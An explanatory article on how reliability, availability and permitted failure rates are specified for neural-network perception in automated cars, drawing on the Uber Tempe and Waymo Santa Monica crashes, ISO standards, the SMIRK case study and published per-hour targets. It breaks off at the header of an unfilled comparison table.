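# Reliability and availability requirements for learned perception in automated driving

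## What perception does in an automated car and how it fails

Perception is the part of an automated car that uses trained neural networks to turn raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the road. If perception misses a cyclist, the car will not brake for the cyclist. Manufacturers and regulators therefore have to specify how good the picture must be, which they do in terms of performance in given conditions, failure rate, availability (the share of intended operating time in which the car can do its job at the required quality) and the system's ability to detect when its perception is poor.

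How much a perception error matters depends a good deal on who is driving. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) includes a table of automation levels, in which the human does less as the level rises from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the system steers, brakes or does both while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is an example. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A level 3 ADS can still ask a person to take over, but a level 4 ADS has to manage without one. An attentive driver may catch errors that driver assistance makes, whereas an ADS has no supervisor. Systems at levels 1 to 4 also have an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and light for which their developers designed them.

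### From sensor signal to braking

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car running on a level 4 ADS hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The girl had got out of a car and hurried across the street, passing in front of that car and behind a large SUV stopped ahead of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The air was clear and the road was dry. The Waymo braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries.

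A car like this one uses cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture colour, lettering and the state of traffic lights, but a single image does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return (about 0.2 microseconds for an object 30 metres away) to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night. Radar does the same with radio waves, but also measures speed and copes better with rain and snow. Waymo (2026) says its newest cameras can pick out detail in deep shadow under direct glare, but it also fits them with cleaning systems and relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited.

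Cameras, lidar and radar output brightness values, points and echoes, and a neural network has to find a child in that data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder, a network that combines data from all three sensors over time. It produces objects, their attributes and "embeddings", which are lists of numbers that carry information the object labels leave out. When the girl first came past the SUV, the encoder would perhaps have had only a few lidar points and a camera image of part of her head.

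A single detection gives an object's position but not its direction of travel. A tracker therefore matches detections of the same object over time and uses them to work out its speed and heading. It also keeps track of the object when the network briefly misses it. The result is usually an object list, with one entry for each road user. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this list as the interface between perception and planning, the software that determines what the car does. Planning predicts where each object will go and compares that with the car's own path. In Waymo's design, another network produces the predictions and the planned path, and a separate onboard validation layer checks the path before the car follows it.

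Some automated cars don't produce a list of objects for an engineer to inspect. A network that turns images directly into a steering and braking plan may represent a pedestrian only implicitly, in its internal numbers. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's design as a hybrid that combines a sensor fusion encoder with a part that resembles how Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems. Waymo keeps an explicit representation of objects partly because it can check them while the car is driving.

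According to Waymo's own account in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the chain worked in Santa Monica. The system detected the girl as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model of an attentive human driver predicts about 14 mph in the same situation. But no object list can include a child completely hidden by an SUV. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days later. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) focuses on whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, which is mostly a question about planning.

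### How the picture goes wrong

Perception can fail in several ways. It can miss an object, such as a running child, which is called a false negative. It can also report an object that isn't there, called a false object or ghost. For example, if it detects a figure on a poster as a pedestrian, the car may brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. It can give an object the wrong class. If the child is classified as a cyclist, planning will predict that she moves like one. Position or speed can also be wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) puts the typical speed difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian at about 3 metres per second, so an error of that size can make a running child appear to be standing still.

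Perception can also fail by losing track of an object it has already detected. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker keeps the car on record when detections are missed, but drops it after nine misses in a row. By the paper's calculation, five more misses then lead to a crash. A single miss is harmless in this case, but the fourteen consecutive misses that lead to a crash take less than 1.5 seconds at ten images a second.

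A perception system can also put the car in the wrong place on its map. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) includes this failure, called mislocalisation, along with misread traffic lights.

The type assigned to an error depends partly on how the tester pairs objects on the list with real ones. Hoss and colleagues mention a benchmark that excludes pairs more than 2 metres apart. Under that rule, a pedestrian whom the system places 3 metres from her true position counts as one missed object plus one ghost. Errors of the same type can also differ in severity. *The missing link* (2021) points out that missing a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while missing one far away may be benign. The direction of the error also matters, because a ghost makes a safe road look dangerous, while a missed car, or one that is nearer than the system reports,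 makes a dangerous road look safe. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes a similar distinction when it traces how perception errors lead to collisions.

A 2018 crash shows several of these errors compounding. On the night of 18 March, a car running Uber's prototype ADS, with a human operator on board to oversee it, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar data, it classified her as an unknown object at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds. The label then alternated between the two for about a second, and at 2.6 seconds it changed to bicycle.

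Each time the system changed the woman's label, it stopped using her earlier tracking history. It kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane like a car or bicycle, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 23 metres away from her, and stopping from 43 mph at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared takes about 26 metres.

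Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause used up most of the time that remained after the labelling errors. Uber later removed it and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

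### Working parts that fall short

The Uber system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and these remedies were design changes. ISO 21448 calls this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of a system that works as built. It may be a gap in the specification, as when Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, or a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range. The insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour when the scene contains a triggering condition, a circumstance in which the limit matters. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A snapped camera cable, by contrast, is a fault and needs a different remedy.

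Driver assistance has the same weakness. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If perception mistakes a similar road alongside a motorway for the motorway itself, the car offers the function and the driver accepts, even though every component is working. The conventional fault analysis gave this hazard no safety rating because the driver was considered responsible for activating the function in the right place.

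Three standards cover different sources of risk in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and its vocabulary is in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers risks from AI components.

Functional insufficiencies are harder to find because no one can fully specify what perception should do. A reviewer can check a conventional brake controller's code against each of its requirements, but rules capture a concept like "pedestrian" only in part, as Hoss and colleagues explain. A rule that defines a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs would miss a wheelchair user, and probably someone carrying a sheet of plywood. Developers instead collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and training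 adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output matches the marks.

The training examples stand in for the specification, and the network contains no rule about pedestrians that a reviewer could read and correct. A developer can still set performance requirements, such as how quickly and at what range the system must detect a person. But borderline cases of what counts as a person remain undefined, so testing can never be complete. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists possible consequences, including poor performance on scenes unlike the training data, errors caused by small disturbances of the input, and high confidence in physically impossible detections such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

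### Reliability, availability and safety

Reliability, in the definition Hoss and colleagues adopt, is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unacceptable losses. Availability is the share of intended operating time in which the system can deliver its function at the required quality.

A car that will not start is about as safe as a car can be, but its availability is zero, and so is its reliability if the requirement is to carry a passenger on request. In the Tempe crash, the one-second pause was reliable, because it operated exactly as Uber had specified, but it was dangerous. Both problems occur in milder form in any car with a monitor that checks its perception. The monitor's false alarms reduce availability, and the errors it misses reach the planner. A developer can always make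 a car safer by having it refuse to drive more often, so a safety figure means little without an availability figure.

### Visible causes and silent failures

Errors of any type can also be classified by whether a person looking at the scene could see a cause, such as fog, glare, darkness or a dirty lens, and by whether the system detects the error. If the system does not detect an error, the failure is silent.

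| | The system notices | The system does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **A person could see a cause** | Ice covers a sensor; the system registers the blockage and brings the car to a stop. | Low sun washes out the camera image; the car keeps its speed, and a pedestrian is missing from the list. |
| **A person would see no cause** | In clear daylight the camera network reports a pedestrian where lidar finds empty road; a monitor flags the conflict. | In clear daylight the network misses a stopped car, is confident that the road is free, and no other check contradicts it. |

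Glare that the car fails to detect therefore causes a silent failure in a visible condition, the pattern at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system. A car can also detect that its perception may be failing when there is no visible cause. Abbaspour and colleagues sketch a rule for their motorway function that has the system compute, at least five times a second, its confidence that the car is inside its ODD. If that confidence drops below 0.80, the system has 100 milliseconds to start alerting the driver and slowing down. Such a rule helps only when confidence falls as perception gets worse, and the example of the floating pedestrians suggests that it may not.

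The Tempe crash happened at night, but lidar and radar supply their own illumination, and both had detected the woman more than five seconds before impact. Poor light therefore does not explain why the system kept changing how it classified her.

The road sign in ISO's example poses the opposite difficulty. The triggering condition can be described only as whatever led to the mistake, and a driver passing the sign would have noticed nothing odd. Testers can wait for fog, drive into a low sun or smear dirt on a lens, and then count what the system misses. They have no comparable way to test for an error whose cause nobody can see, and if the failure is also silent, the car may not flag it in its logs. It is unclear whether good results in fog, glare and darkness support any claim about failures that are rarer or have no visible cause.

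## Performance stated for given conditions

A claim that a car's perception system works well in fog, glare or darkness is based on counts of the objects it detected and missed. A tester gets these counts by comparing the system's object list with a reference that marks every real object. Human labellers create the reference for real recordings, and the simulator generates it for simulated ones.

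### Recall, precision and detection range

Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real:

recall = correct detections / (correct detections + misses)

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false alarms)

If 200 pedestrians cross in front of a test car and the system detects 190 of them but also raises 21 false alarms, its recall is 95% and its precision is about 90%. Precision depends on how many pedestrians there were to detect. On an empty motorway, the same 21 false alarms would give a precision of zero, so developers often state false alarms per image or per hour instead.

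The network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the developer chooses the score above which the car treats the pedestrian as real. Lowering that threshold usually raises recall, the share of pedestrians detected, but also produces more false alarms. A recall figure therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

Detection range is the greatest distance at which recall reaches a stated level. Without that level, a claim that a system detects pedestrians at 80 metres could mean that it detects nearly all of them or one in three.

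All three measures depend on the scene. A pedestrian at 80 metres covers about a sixteenth as many pixels as at 20 metres. Darkness lowers contrast, fog scatters light, a parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs, and a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. A usable figure therefore includes the distance, light, weather, occlusion (how much of the object is hidden) and object type. An example is the share of unobstructed adults that the system detects at 60 metres on a dry, unlit road.

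### What one average hides

Suppose a network finds 99.5% of pedestrians in clear light and 80% in glare, and that pedestrians are equally common in both. If glare makes up 5% of driving, average recall is 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 80%, or 98.5%. If the same car moves to a place where glare makes up 20% of driving, average recall falls to 95.6% even though the network is unchanged, because the average depends partly on the route.

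Average recall also doesn't show where the misses occur. If recall is 99.5% in clear light and 80% in glare, about two thirds of the missed pedestrians are in glare, even when only 5% of all pedestrians are. Raising recall in clear light to 99.9% would improve the average as much as raising recall in glare to 87.6%, so a developer can improve the average without improving detection in glare.

### Pedestrian braking by day and by night

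Real crashes show the same effect. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a driver-assistance function that brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, compared cars with the function to the same models without it. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) draws on nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020. The equipped cars had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes.

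The researchers had lighting details for nearly 650 of those crashes. The function cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), so the 27% figure is a poor guide to how many deaths the function prevents.

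*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, the source of these figures, had a fairly careful design. It compared crash rates per insured vehicle year, and it also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the function cannot influence. But darkness may not explain the whole gap, because the function also showed no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, and unlit roads are often fast.

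Track tests can hold speed constant. IIHS put eight small SUVs through its standard pedestrian test in full darkness and scored them by its daytime rules. Performance generally fell enough to lower a car from the top rating, "superior", to "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that relied on radar alone. It did as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight, so a small drop between conditions does not prove good performance in either.

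Those results are out of date. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that cars avoided 60% of night collisions, up from 0% in AAA's 2019 tests. On a closed course, AAA drove cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that crossed their path at a right angle. In daylight, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy in high-visibility clothing, but at night the clothing sometimes interfered with detection.

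The 60% is also an average across the four cars in the test. Carscoops reported that the 2025 Toyota Camry avoided every night collision. If each car made the same number of runs, the other three together avoided only about 47%. The test also used one speed and one crossing angle, so it does not show whether the newer systems work on fast roads or in turns, where IIHS had found no benefit from the older ones.

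Rating bodies have since added darkness to their tests. To win IIHS's highest award in 2026, a car needs a good rating in a pedestrian test that covers day and night, according to FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards*. Commercial vehicles have done worse in testing, and Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks* reports that marginal and poor ratings were common when IIHS first ran cargo vans and heavy pickups through its crash-avoidance tests.

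All of these figures describe driver assistance, and they measure the whole chain from sensor to brake. A car that detects the dummy but brakes too late fails in the same way as one that never detects it, so a developer needs separate requirements for perception to find out which happened.

### Writing the requirement

Standards leave much of this work to the manufacturer. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate. Hoss and colleagues point out that it does not prescribe how to test for them.

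*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing the conditions into the performance requirement. In its example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under every condition in a named set.

The named sets come from a table of 22 factors that can degrade a camera image, including misalignment, lens scratches, low light and windscreen distortion. Each factor has two or three states, such as normal, low and high. Engineers sort the factors into five groups, list the combinations of states within each group and remove the impossible ones. That leaves 252 combinations, and each defines the conditions for one requirement.

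The number is manageable only because the groups stay separate. A real camera can have a scratched lens, an ageing chip and low light all at once, and combining the five groups gives about 80 million cases. The proposal leaves the choice of which to test first to future work. It also defines the "high" state of scratching as one that impairs object detection, so no detector could meet a requirement to detect objects well in that state. Defining the state by the length or depth of the scratch would avoid this circularity.

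### SMIRK, a worked case

Manufacturers rarely publish their perception requirements together with the results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) gives both for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK is a level 1 driver assistance system and exists only in a simulator. Its ODD is about as easy as an ODD can be: a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

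In SMIRK, radar first detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If the time is under 4 seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, then compresses and reconstructs the part of the image that shows the object. It is better at reconstructing objects that resemble its training images, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object, which SMIRK rejects. If the object also passes a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes as hard as it can.

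The developers considered two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a pedestrian who is not there can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The requirements therefore allow misses in 7% of images within 50 metres but false alarms in only 0.1% of images within 80 metres. An ADS has no driver to brake after a miss, so its developer could not adopt the 7% limit.

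Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. The images showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
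|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms, within 80 m | at most 0.1% of images | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in five consecutive images, within 80 m | at most 1% of sequences as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row include images that contain no pedestrian, so they are not recall. Recall within 80 metres, calculated from the same counts, was 99.9% for the network alone and 98.0% with the filter. SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres.

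Neither version of SMIRK meets all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it does. The network alone raises too many false alarms. Its developers set the confidence threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on their development images, but the rate doubled on new images from the same simulator. Adding the filter brings false alarms well below the limit but multiplies the number of misses within 50 metres by about 18. With the filter, the system passes the five-image rule only because the testers allowed 3% of sequences to fail, while the written requirement allows 1%.

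Most of the extra misses also involve one person. The filter wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians whom the network had found, and 2,546 of those images showed the construction worker. The overall miss rate of 3.2% does not show this. SMIRK also never re-evaluates a rejected object, so one wrong rejection can cause it to miss the pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

Some false alarms are harmless. Most of those that remained with the filter on occurred when the network detected a distant child but drew a poorly fitting box. Braking would have been correct in those cases.

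In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, the complete system started braking at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 16 metres per second and ran towards it. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second, even though perception had met all its requirements.

It is doubtful how far these numbers would apply to a real road. Almost nothing in SMIRK's scenery changes except the clouds, so the false alarm rate mostly reflects how the system handles the few shapes the engineers put there. The 93% limit came from an example in a guidance document, and the developers checked that SMIRK could reach it, but no one derived the limits from an acceptable number of injuries.

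### People as the yardstick

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the limit on human vision. They argue that a change to an image should not affect the network if it does not affect what people see in the image.

This requires a scale for how much an image has changed. The researchers use visual information fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Visual change is 1 minus that value. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 if nothing recognisable is left. Image editor settings are unsuitable as a scale because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph but hide it in a pale one.

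To find the human limit, the researchers showed pictures to about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and used a statistical test to find the level at which people became less accurate than on the originals. This limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter.

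The network must be at least as accurate on images altered up to the human limit as on the originals. A second version of this requirement is only that the network give the same answer before and after the change. This version doesn't require labeled images, so a developer could apply it to ordinary road recordings.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Under noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. A network passed if its measured drop in accuracy plus an allowance for sampling error was zero or less. In this case the allowance was about one percentage point, so even a network that lost no accuracy would have failed.

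*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of a gap. It compared networks with 7,718 human participants on 16 categories of object, using 14 kinds of image corruption across the full range from none to total. No network matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better at particular levels. Both studies predate today's networks.

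A more basic weakness is that the measure captures only the drop in performance when pictures are degraded. A network that misses one car in ten in the clear, original pictures passes if it also misses one in ten through frost. The requirement therefore does not limit failures without a visible cause, because those already occur in the original pictures.

A requirement based on human performance sets no target for conditions in which people fail. Three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen at night, according to IIHS, so human night vision is a poor standard for a car, especially one with lidar.

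The experiment also differs greatly from driving. A driver watches a scene for seconds and sees things move, so showing people an image for 200 milliseconds probably understates how much degradation they can tolerate. The researchers expect the method to work for locating objects as well, but they tested it only on naming them. The limits also don't transfer between sets of images. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on images with much lower resolution. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the experiment for its own cameras and roads. Even then, it would cover only changes to the pixels, such as blur or noise, and not a pedestrian half hidden behind a van.

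### Errors weighted by their effect on driving

Recall does not distinguish isolated misses from long runs of misses. Two detectors might each process ten images a second with a recall of 95%. The first misses at random, so the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in five particular consecutive images is about one in three million. The second misses one pedestrian in twenty from the first image to the last, so it is the only one of the two likely to cause a collision.

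SMIRK's five-image rule is a simple attempt to tell such detectors apart. *The missing link* goes further by defining a hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. In one example, an ADS is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the dangerous sequences are those that make it treat the road as clear for long enough to pull out. Patterns can specify distance and persistence, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of images. The developer then measures how often the detector produces these patterns. Other errors do not count against safety, although too many can make the ride jerky.

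Working out the error patterns takes analysis and experiments with the particular car. A cautious planner that waits for a long gap can tolerate errors that would be fatal with a less cautious one. Whether a detector is good enough therefore depends on the car as well as the detector.

A benchmark score cannot serve as a safety requirement because a typical benchmark averages over images collected elsewhere, scores each image separately and involves no planner. *The missing link* illustrates the gap between detector scores and crash rates with two sample claims from an earlier template for safety arguments. The first is that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no step that leads from the 87% to the 89 crashes. Estimating how many crashes an improvement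 to 90% would prevent requires knowing how long each miss lasts, how often misses happen at red lights and what the car does next.

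## Deriving a permitted failure rate for perception

No perception system meets its requirements every time. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the development of BMW's first level 3 ADS, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses a hypothetical requirement that the system detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. Intensive testing will always find cases where the system fails to meet it. A developer therefore has to decide how often perception may fail, which depends on what counts as a failure.

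Many errors are harmless, such as missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) therefore counts a sensing failure only if it could lead to a crash. Mobileye, a developer of driver assistance and ADSs, defines a perception error more narrowly, as one that inevitably leads to a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* counts an error as safety-relevant if it reverses the planner's assessment of whether the car is safe, for example when the real gap to the car ahead is shorter than the safe distance but the perceived gap is longer. The error is severe if the resulting collision could seriously injure or kill someone.

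False alarms are harder to classify. Weast argues that they cause no crashes as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but many drivers don't. *MTBF Model* calculates that at 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the car brake hard for one second can cause a severe collision if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. BMW treats unnecessary braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement.

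### Frames, encounters and hours

A detector's error rate is measured per frame (a single camera image or lidar sweep), but a crash happens in an encounter that lasts many frames, and safety targets are usually set per hour. Converting between these units requires knowing how errors cluster across frames.

SMIRK's limit allows the detector to miss 7% of frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of ten in a row is 0.07 to the tenth power, or about 3 in a trillion. If the detector instead misses a given pedestrian either in every frame or in none, the chance is 7%, about 25 billion times higher.

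Consecutive frames tend to fail together because a network usually makes the same mistake on nearly identical images. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 40 km/h moves about 1.1 metres between frames, so a pedestrian appears in the same clothes against almost the same background. SMIRK's filter probably kept rejecting the construction worker for roughly this reason.

Whether location errors are independent from frame to frame also depends on their cause. *The missing link* treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent, because the drops and flakes are always moving. But an error caused by the way an oncoming car's surface reflects laser light recurs in every frame.

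To get from encounters to hours, the developer multiplies by how often the encounter happens. For short situations, such as another car cutting in, Werling and colleagues use this formula:

injuries per hour = situations per hour × chance that the system fails in one × chance that the failure causes a collision × chance that the collision injures someone

For long-lasting situations, such as following a truck, the first two terms become the share of driving time spent in the situation and the number of failures per hour within it.

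A car that detects an obstacle too late to stop may still brake enough to hit it at a much lower speed. BMW's framework therefore records the distance at which each sensor channel locates the obstacle accurately enough, rather than treating every late detection as a total failure.

### From a crash target to a perception target

The derivation starts from a risk benchmark, usually human driving. Under BMW's rule, the ADS must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at each level of injury, by a safety factor greater than one. The rule excludes crashes that other road users cause and the ADS cannot prevent. In an example with illustrative numbers, a billion hours of human driving lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. The benchmark for severe injury or death is therefore 150 per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

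The developer next decides how much of the permitted risk perception may use up, and allows for errors that do no harm:

permitted perception errors per hour = permitted crashes per hour × perception's share / share of errors that cause a crash

Suppose the target is one severe crash per million hours, perception is allowed half of that rate, and one relevant perception error in five causes a severe crash. Perception may then make 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ relevant errors per hour, or one every 400,000 hours.

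How to divide the permitted failure rate among perception, planning and actuation (braking and steering) is a choice, and *MTBF Model* assigns all of it to perception. It assumes that redundant hardware handles actuation failures and that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and responses, prevents planning errors. Mobileye, which developed RSS, likewise aims for zero crashes caused by planning. But RSS relies on assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, and a planner that follows the formulas can still crash if an assumption is wrong. Assigning none of the rate to planning also leaves no allowance for a planner that is not cautious enough, a possibility that NHTSA is examining in the Santa Monica case.

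BMW divides its budget by situation instead. In one of its examples, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane. This happens about once every 50 hours. If the ADS didn't react, it would always hit the stopped vehicle, and one in ten of these collisions would be fatal, causing one death every 500 hours. BMW allows this situation one death per billion hours, so the permitted chance of failure is 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in two million encounters. Perception has to do at least this well because the car cannot brake for something it hasn't detected.

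The same calculation can show that no requirement is needed. In BMW's example, a tree falls into the gap between the ADS and the car ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which is rare enough to accept the risk even though the system would never react. The calculation can also rule out a feature. In a third example, automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the engineers drop the function.

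The permitted failure rate is much higher for driver assistance. For a lane-keeping function, Werling and colleagues suggest that one failure every 1,000 hours could be acceptable. A simple limit on steering force prevents violent swerves, and the driver can correct a gentle drift.

### Following a car on a German motorway

*MTBF Model* works through the whole calculation for one case, in which a car following another on a German motorway fails to detect it. The model takes its traffic data from highD, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. It treats a situation as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if that car is moving more slowly than the one behind and a collision is less than five seconds away.

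| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five happens when it can cause a crash. (The paper prints this total as 0.176 at one point, but its results use 19.9%.) If the miss rate is the same at every speed, the formula is short:

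severe crashes per hour = severe misses per hour × 0.199

For a target of 10⁶ hours between severe crashes, the permitted rate is 10⁻⁶ / 0.199, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is one severe miss every 200,000 hours. The paper's headline requirement of a rate below 10⁻⁵ is a loose rounding, because a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ would produce a severe crash every 500,000 hours.

The introduction gives that 10⁻⁵ without a unit, but the results and conclusion show that it means errors per hour. A detector running at ten frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour, so 10⁻⁵ errors per frame would mean a severe crash about every 14 hours.

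By the paper's estimate, human drivers on these motorways have a severe accident every 130,000 hours, so the target is nearly eight times better. The permitted rate may not achieve this target, because the model assumes that misses are no more likely in dangerous situations than at other times. If all misses happened in dangerous situations, each would cause a crash, and the permitted rate would have to be five times lower. The 19.9% figure is also uncertain, since the distribution of speeds in highD still shifted with each added recording, and an ADS may not keep the same distances as the human drivers in the data.

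The model also counts each missed frame as a separate error. The researchers ran a lidar-only detector on 1.4 hours of other recordings and found three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting frames gives about 12 errors per hour (the paper mistakenly prints "errors/second") and a severe crash every 0.4 hours. Counting the three misses as single events would give a crash every 2.3 hours. Neither figure is a good guide to how a commercial ADS would perform, because the detector was an academic one that found about 90% of objects, the recordings were not from motorways, and the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

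The definition of an error matters as much as the unit. A car that just meets the permitted rate has 200,000 hours between perception errors as *MTBF Model* defines them. The same car has a million hours between errors under Mobileye's definition, which counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash.

### Ten million hours and a billion hours

Published targets range from a million to a billion hours, partly because they count different events.

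Weast, of Intel, starts from a human driver who causes an injury accident every 50,000 hours. A car that went 10⁶ hours between such accidents would be 20 times better, but a fleet of a million such cars would still have one accident every hour. Weast therefore sets a target of 10⁷ hours between sensing failures that could stop the car from following its safety rules.

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, made a similar argument in 2021. *Intel outlines AV limits of perception* (Spencer, 2021) reports that he divided the 3.2 trillion miles driven in the US each year by six million crashes, assuming that drivers are at fault in half of their crashes and average 20 mph. The result was one at-fault crash every 50,000 hours. Shashua said that perception has to be 1,000 times better, which works out to one failure every 5 × 10⁷ hours.

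Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimated about one death per million hours of human driving. They wanted to cut that rate a thousandfold, to one death per 10⁹ hours.

| Source | Hours between events | Event |
|---|---|---|
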